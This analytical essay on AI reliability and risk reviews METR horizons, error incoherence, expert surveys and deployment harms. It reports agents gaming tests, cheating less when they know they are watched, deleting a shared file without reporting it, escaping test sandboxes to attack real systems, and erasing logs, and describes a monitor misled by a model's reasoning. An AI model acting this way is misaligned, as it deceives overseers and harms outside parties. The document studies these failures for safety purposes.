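| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

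Each tenfold cut in an agent's error rate per step lets it attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. An agent can also reduce its effective error rate by correcting its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%.

METR measures something similar with real tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it should complete 80% of the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR results relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

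If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 it was five and a half times as long, which suggests that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. METR found this variation among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always completed about a third of them, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from differences between tasks, and users can learn to avoid the kinds of task it fails.

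The 50% horizon has grown quickly since then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure such models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

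METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, all of them very short. For GPT-5, a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, drawn through its 50% and 80% horizons, gives a rough figure of half a minute. Cotra notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, and if the curve kept its shape, the success rate on a given task would take about fifteen months to rise from 50% to 80%, and more than four years to rise from 50% to 99%. Horizons grew much faster than that between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so these times may now be shorter.

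Unreliability on any particular software task looks temporary, but there may be a long period when AI can usually do the task and still fails too often for people to stop checking its work. Safety work that makes failures visible or limits their damage is most useful during that period. As AI becomes reliable at some tasks, it keeps reaching this stage on new ones.

AI systems may take longer to become reliable at work without a clear measure of success. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June and found them too easy to establish the limits of the model's ability. Yet the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. In its November 2026 summary, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate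 AI research. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### Random and systematic errors

How an agent fails also affects what people can do about it. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time. If its errors are random, a company can run three copies and take the majority answer, which will be right 97% of the time. But if all the copies make the same mistakes, the majority answer will still be right only 90% of the time.

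Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of error by asking models the same question at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. Statisticians divide error into bias, which is how far the typical answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from each other:

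$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

An incoherence of 0 means that a model always errs in the same way, as it would if it were steadily pursuing the wrong goal. An incoherence of 1 means that its errors follow no pattern.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern by itself, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones but clearly more incoherent.

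Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The errors that remained were more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more random, though this trend was noisy. Combining several answers reduced incoherence, as the example of the three copies would suggest.

Hägele and colleagues expect very capable AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a goal nobody intended. But higher incoherence in larger models doesn't show that they behave more erratically overall, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount. If a small model has an error of 40, of which 20 is variance, and a large model has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance, incoherence rises from 50% to 80% while random error falls from 20 to 8.

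It is also limited evidence about takeover. The models tested are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and the method only works on tasks with a known right answer, which a long project with many acceptable outcomes doesn't have. Even if only a small share of errors is systematic, that share could matter most if it includes attempts to deceive the people in charge.

### Cheating

Some failures are what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent meets the criteria it is scored on without doing the job properly. In one test by the security company Gray Swan, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

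Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how often 20 models do this in 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The results include:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
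| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but errors of that size could not plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the developer's training methods probably matter a good deal, whatever the effect of capability. Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, is not negligible for an agent that works all day. At that rate, an agent that faced a hundred such situations would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once, although these situations are presumably rarer in ordinary work.

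Unlike incompetence, cheating raises an agent's test score, so the failure looks like a success. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that they passed 41.5% on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had looked up published solutions, and others had read the answer from the test's own files. Strict instructions and threats of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the prompts. Greater ability may not reduce cheating, since a better programmer can also find better ways around a test.

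Cheating also undermines the usual protection of having several agents check each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of the agents that had once seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A majority vote among such agents would offer little protection, because their failures are not independent.

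Low cheating rates may also be partly a response to being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, then added a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, cheating may be getting harder to measure as well as rarer in newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

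This kind of unreliability is the hardest to dismiss as temporary when deciding how much priority to give safety work. Its drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can reduce it, but doing so takes work that is itself safety research.

### What happens outside the test

None of these experiments can measure how much harm a given error rate will cause, because that depends on how people use the system. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone. Test scores also don't account for how serious a mistake is, so a wrong line in a draft email and a wrong command to a hospital database can each count as one failed task.

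The tests also differ from ordinary jobs. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most work involves other people and knowledge that nobody has written down. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result rather than using an automatic score. But a company can choose which tasks to give to AI and add safeguards that a benchmark lacks, so its agents may fail less often than agents do in the tests.

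Better reliability can even lead to more harm if people respond by using a system more and checking it less. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of 1,000 tasks a day and human reviewers catch nine in ten of the failures, so five get through. A later version fails on only 0.5% of tasks, so the company gives it 50,000 tasks a day and cuts back on reviewing. Reviewers now catch only a fifth of its 250 daily failures. Although the agent fails a tenth as often, 200 errors a day get through instead of five.

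## The record of harm from deployed systems that fell short

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that language models will lead to AGI but considers them dangerous. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he distinguished the danger of superintelligent machines from "MAI risk", the danger of mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and connected to other software. He argued that intelligence matters less than power, which usually depends on access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

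The essay combines two worries. One is that systems will fail people who rely on them. The other is that criminals and terrorists will use them, which requires the systems to work fairly well. The record of deployed systems is mostly evidence about the first worry.

Marcus titled an earlier essay *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, but in August 2026 he told Brangham and Norris of PBS NewsHour that agents were getting stronger, though they were "fundamentally not actually that smart". He wanted industry standards that change with the technology, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. In September he called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), and a day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. In October he warned that AI would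 cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. His doubts have led him to want more control over the systems people use now and less attention to extinction.

### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that even critics of AI tend to assume that it works. They wrote that the fear of losing control of a superintelligent machine presupposes an industry that can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. They started with a list of more than 800 controversies compiled by journalism professionals, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four groups. The table uses their examples, but its last column is not from the paper.

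| Kind of failure | Example | Would a more capable system help? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Software that infers "criminality" from someone's appearance | No, because the information is not there |
| Engineering failure | Idaho's formula for disability benefits, whose developers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty | Only a little, because the data would still be bad |
| Failure after deployment | A Google search result that gave advice on what *not* to do during a seizure as advice on what to do | Yes |
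| Communication failure | Amazon's face recognition, promoted with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%, though Amazon later said police should use 95% or 99% | No, because the fault is in the selling |

Progress in AI would therefore leave many of these failures in place. Raji and colleagues add that when a product doesn't work, nobody needs to weigh its harms against its benefits, because it should not be on the market. That is right about the criminality detector, but most deployed systems work some of the time, and someone does have to weigh their harms against their benefits.

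### Uses, failures and damage

The total harm from a system's failures is

$$\text{harm} = N \times f \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $f$ the share that fail and $d$ the average damage per failure. If errors fall from 1% to 0.1% while uses rise from 1 million to 50 million, failures rise from 10,000 to 50,000. A tenfold improvement reduces the number of failures only if use grows less than tenfold. The damage per failure may rise as well, because people give better systems more serious work.

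This is the arithmetic behind Marcus's worry, but it leaves out what would have happened without the system. If people did the same task with a failure rate $f_0$ and damage $d_0$, the harm the system adds is

$$N \times (f d - f_0 d_0)$$

Suppose people get the same task wrong 0.5% of the time, and their mistakes do the same damage. In the first year they would have made 5,000 mistakes where the system made 10,000, so using the system increased harm. Later, over 50 million uses, they would have made 250,000 mistakes where the system made 50,000. The number of AI failures grew fivefold even though the system went from worse than people to much better. But if most of those 50 million tasks would not have been done without the system, most of its 50,000 failures are additional harm.

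### A warning system in hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at Michigan Medicine later tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations. It ranked patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with 76–83% on Epic's fact sheet and 50% for guessing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. It caught only a third of the cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two Houston emergency departments the tool caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

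Narayanan and Kapoor write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that one input to Epic's sepsis warning tool was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made the tool look accurate on old records, but a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics for sepsis doesn't need the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor say such errors are hard to catch because modern models are complex. But the tool's first version used a form of logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in use, so the same mistake can go unnoticed in simple systems too.

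Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each tuned it to their own patients, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the cases it could score. It can't give accurate scores in the first hour without a blood count, so it could not warn about some patients.

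| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of scorable cases | Alerts that were right | False alerts per correct one | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 6.7 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 2.8 | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 3.0 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4.0 | 20% |

At the same setting, only 7–14% of the first version's alerts were correct, so the new model cut false alarms by about half. But it caught only about 42% of cases at Michigan when the patients it could not score are included. With Emory's threshold, it would have caught even fewer there.

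False alerts also look worse when researchers count them one by one, as doctors encounter them. Wong and colleagues' percentages count each patient once. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, assessed the scores hour by hour at three Boston-area hospitals and found 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute the tool for some hours after an alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the tool's predictions became little better than chance, probably because early false alerts muted later, correct warnings. The hospitals used a version that nobody had tuned to their patients, which probably made the results worse.

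When a sepsis prediction tool misses a case, it harms the patient only if staff would have noticed the sepsis sooner without the tool. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites 1.7 million adult sepsis hospitalizations a year in the United States, and research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Suppose that misplaced trust in a tool delayed treatment by an hour for 5% of these patients, or 85,000 people, and that one in ten of them would have died even without the delay. If the link is causal, the delay would cause about 340 more deaths. A tool that brought treatment forward by an hour for the same patients would prevent about as many.

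Some warning systems do speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of trials, describes a randomized project with 598 emergency patients in which a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The message helped because the pharmacist could act on it.

Epic's newer model reduced the problem, but better oversight would have prevented much of it years earlier, because any hospital could have found the fault by comparing the alerts with its own patients' outcomes. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first. Epic agrees that hospitals should test its models locally. When a later review criticized the models, a spokesperson told Vaidya, a reporter for TechTarget, that most of the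 studies covered the first generation and that Epic already advises customers to validate and customize the models.

### Automated accusations

Michigan's MiDAS system looked for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, according to Raji and colleagues. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had two young children and had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him.

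These systems had far fewer failures than a popular chatbot, but each failure did a lot of damage that would have been cheap to prevent. Suppose a caseworker needs two hours, at $50 an hour, to check a flag before the state acts on it. If a false accusation does $20,000 of damage, the check pays for itself whenever more than one flag in 200 is false. Better AI therefore makes oversight harder to keep. If half the flags are false, each $100 check prevents $10,000 of damage on average, and any sensible manager would keep it. If one in 300 is false, the check costs more than it saves, although a large program would still accuse many innocent people.

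A human check works only if the human can overrule the machine. In Idaho, the officials who heard appeals against the disability formula said it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question its results. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for students who had paid others to sit their English exams. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began canceling visas without an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later estimated the method's error rate at between 1% and 30%. If that is the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations.

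None of these harms required advanced AI, and some benefit systems of this kind use no machine learning. A better model would have accused fewer innocent people in Michigan, but requiring a caseworker to confirm each accusation would have been a more reliable fix. Not deploying the system would also have prevented its errors, but the state would have missed some fraud or had to pay investigators to find it.

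### Invented court cases

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

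The total keeps growing, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the part of the fourth before the article. He mainly credits better AI, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Meanwhile, the use of AI in legal work has been rising. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If courts are catching as large a share of the fakes as before, the failure rate has fallen faster than use has grown, which is the opposite of the example with 50 million uses.

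Part of the decline may not be real, because Charlotin finds some cases late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about a third more than the database held at the end of 2025. The third quarter will match the first if he finds another 86 cases from it.

A false citation usually does modest damage. It wastes a judge's time and may cost a lawyer a fine, though a litigant can lose an argument that might have succeeded with a real precedent. Better AI has helped prevent false citations, and oversight would prevent nearly all the rest, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking. Banning AI from legal work would be a poor remedy, since most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who often use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. Bad arguments built on real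 cases are harder to catch. Hicks includes arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes, and those are unlikely to end up in a database of fakes.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published analyses in which its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. The cars also make mistakes that few people would. For example, they have responded wrongly to traffic cones at construction sites.

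If driverless cars had half as many injury crashes as people, they could still behave very strangely in rare situations. This matters because the cars share software, so a flaw that confuses one car at a construction site can affect every car that meets the same cones, while a human driver's confusion is usually limited to that driver. A bad update could also suddenly make the cars less safe, so that their good record no longer applied.

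Keeping the cars off all roads would prevent such mistakes, but it would lead to more injuries if Waymo's analyses are right. The lasting remedy is software that can handle construction sites. Until that exists, a good substitute is a regulator that can suspend one kind of driving instead of all of it.

US investigators named missing safeguards among the probable causes of earlier fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles, Raji and colleagues note. The missing safeguards included alerts for drivers who took their hands off the wheel and remote monitoring of the people supervising the cars. Investigators expected the vehicles' vision to fail sometimes, and faulted the companies for not preparing enough for those failures.

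### Do organizations wait until a system is reliable?

Driverless cars fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that organizations will not trust AI with consequential decisions until it has proved reliable. They note that developing the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly each round of testing could expand.

Several organizations adopted or kept automated systems without establishing that they worked, or despite signs that they didn't. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool before outsiders had shown whether it worked, and Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Britain's Home Office canceled visas on evidence it lacked the expertise to judge. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face-recognition program after a pilot with a reported error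 rate of 100%. Indiana's governor kept an automated welfare system, part of a $1.4 billion contract, while denials of applications rose by 54%.

One difference between these cases may be whether the organization faces consequences for its mistakes. A car company whose vehicle injures someone faces lawsuits, investigations and the loss of its permit. A benefits agency that wrongly accuses a claimant may face no consequences for years. Four or five examples can't establish this, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulation often enforces the limits on risky uses. If so, some of the caution organizations show depends on inspectors, courts and testing requirements, and a skeptic cannot use that caution as a reason to spend less on safety work.

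### Skill joined to poor judgment

All of these systems did harm by doing their jobs badly. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed a different kind of failure, in which models broke into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Brangham and Norris reported.

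Anthropic found four incidents of its own. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, despite clear signs that they were real.

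To test how much that belief mattered, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points within the incident and changed the evidence. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the task history, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission.

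These models combined expert skill with a careless beginner's judgment. People who think weak systems are safe usually assume that a weak system is weak at everything, so one that can't tell a test from the real world should also be too clumsy to break into anything. In the formula for harm, poor judgment raises $f$, the share of uses that go wrong, while skill raises $d$, the damage when they do. Even if skeptics are right that AI lacks common sense, that shouldn't reassure them. Marcus thought the agents didn't understand what they were doing, and he was alarmed by how poorly OpenAI had watched them.

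The incidents are weaker evidence about AI takeover. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide anything, though some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete records of their actions. The models had also been told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that normally block such requests. Anthropic thinks similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

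Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. Better models also help. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's new systems for blocking actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably, but a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to treat the events as unreal.

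### What incident records leave out

Nobody can estimate how often AI fails from a list of its failures. Raji and colleagues drew their 283 cases from a list compiled by journalism professionals, keeping only cases in which the technology had failed. Such a collection is useful for learning how systems go wrong, but it overrepresents failures with a sympathetic victim or a famous company. It also omits successes, such as hospital alerts that worked and crashes that driverless cars avoided. Newspapers rarely report minor harms, such as a nurse's time lost to a false alarm.

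Charlotin's coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. He warns, in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database doesn't track the wider set of fake citations. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so even a perfect count of the fakes would not give a failure rate.

An incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic first found three incidents among 141,006 test runs that could have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed four incidents, or one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the second rate is a poor measure of the risk when a model has that opportunity. The first rate is a closer measure but too low, because the original search missed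 a set of runs with internet access, including the run with the fourth incident.

People also disagree about causes. In December 2026 Nebraska's Supreme Court found two nonexistent cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, though her denial doesn't prove that AI was absent, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. A tracker of AI incidents listed the case anyway, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out. The barrister Matthew Lee's British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), includes both suspected and confirmed cases. Even a company with complete records can misread them. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it said it should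 not have relied so heavily on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. That is more than 60 times the number of cases in Charlotin's database. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. An opponent in court has a reason to look up every citation, while readers of scientific papers seldom have one, so law may well have better oversight than science despite its more famous scandals.

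## Surveys of how doubt and concern go together

Few surveys can show whether people who expect less of AI also want less safety work. Researchers would have to ask the same people how capable they think AI is and how much safety work they want, then publish how the two answers are related. Most publish only separate totals for each question.

Separate totals still narrow the possibilities. If a share $a$ of respondents hold a doubt and a share $b$ want safety work, the share $x$ who do both must satisfy

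$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;x\;\le\;\min(a,\,b)$$

If 70% doubt that AGI is near and 60% want more safety research, at least 30% hold both views, provided the same people answered both questions.

### Forecasters who disagree about the danger

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave much higher odds of extinction than specialist forecasters did. To find out why, the institute brought together eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts in April and May 2023. It found the concerned experts through Open Philanthropy, which funded the institute, and through the effective altruism movement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, which is different from doubting its capability.

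For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three thought the danger was smaller because other people were dealing with it, so their lower estimates give those people little reason to stop.

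Doubt about how capable AI will eventually become explained almost none of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group. The skeptics gave a median chance of 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

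The first of these is a doubt about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The other three are about danger, and someone could hold the same view of them however capable AI became. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, with medians of 30% and 40%.

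Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and that would change their minds. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% names a discovery with a 20% chance of happening. The skeptic would raise the estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. (Weighted by their chances, the two figures have to average 1%, or the skeptic should already have moved.)

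To see whether a crux would bring the groups together, Rosenberg and colleagues compared pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and learning the answer would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 points. Progress in many other capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were poor cruxes. The participants made these forecasts in the spring of 2023, however, and the skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them more than theory, so they might answer differently after the break-ins of 2026.

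Some skeptics wanted action despite their low estimates. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Under Jones's spending model, by contrast, the best amount to spend on a risk as small as the skeptics' 0.12% is zero. A few quotations aren't enough to tell how many of the eleven skeptics wanted action. The study is good evidence about why people disagree, but not about how common each view is, because the institute chose all 22 participants for their strong disagreement.

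### Researchers who doubt that AGI is inevitable

The survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking the two answers in a large sample. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. They asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

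Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). This fits the usual picture of the skeptic, but those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that they tended to see more benefits than risks overall. A government that consulted only the doubters would therefore hear less concern about extinction and less support for rapid development.

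Only 1.4% of all respondents had no worries. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%). One researcher feared how people would deploy "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, but did not fear a rogue superintelligence.

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize that only 3% of researchers named existential risk, but they counted alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment as separate categories. Adding these to existential risk would bring the total to as much as 12%. (Combining misuse with malicious use would give about 20%.) The doubters in this survey may also include people with quite short timelines, since someone who thinks AGI very likely by 2040 might still disagree that it is "inevitable".

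### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

Asking people what worries them most is different from asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. In the autumn of 2023, the research organization AI Impacts asked for probabilities in a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Half of those asked put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher who saw a 5% chance of extinction but thought a flood of misinformation was nearly certain could honestly be among both the 50% in this survey and the 97% in the other survey who named something else as their greatest worry.

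The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that framing the questions this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are.

Wording affected the answers about capability even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be better than people at every task by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation until 2116. Whether a respondent looks skeptical of early dates may therefore depend on which question they got.

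About 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Support was broad even though most of the group forecast AGI to be decades away, but the headline figures are totals, so they don't show whether respondents who expected AGI later were less supportive. The answers also predate most of the progress that has since changed forecasters' minds.

### The AAAI panel of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Two-thirds were academics and about a fifth were students. O'Donovan and colleagues quote its findings that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

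If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% gave both answers. The totals don't show whether the doubters cared more or less about risk than everyone else. They are consistent with all the doubters and almost none of the others choosing the risk-benefit option, but also with all the others and only 70% of the doubters choosing it. The second question is also a poor measure of how much people prioritize safety, because someone who considers AGI a fantasy has a reason not to pursue it even with no interest in safety.

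The AAAI report has more direct questions about safety, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Judging by the published percentages, about 160 people, a third of the sample, answered most of the questions on ethics and safety. Of these, 72% favored technical research as a way to tackle AI safety and 61% favored regulation. These figures can't be compared with the 76% who doubted scaling, because people who choose to answer questions about safety probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

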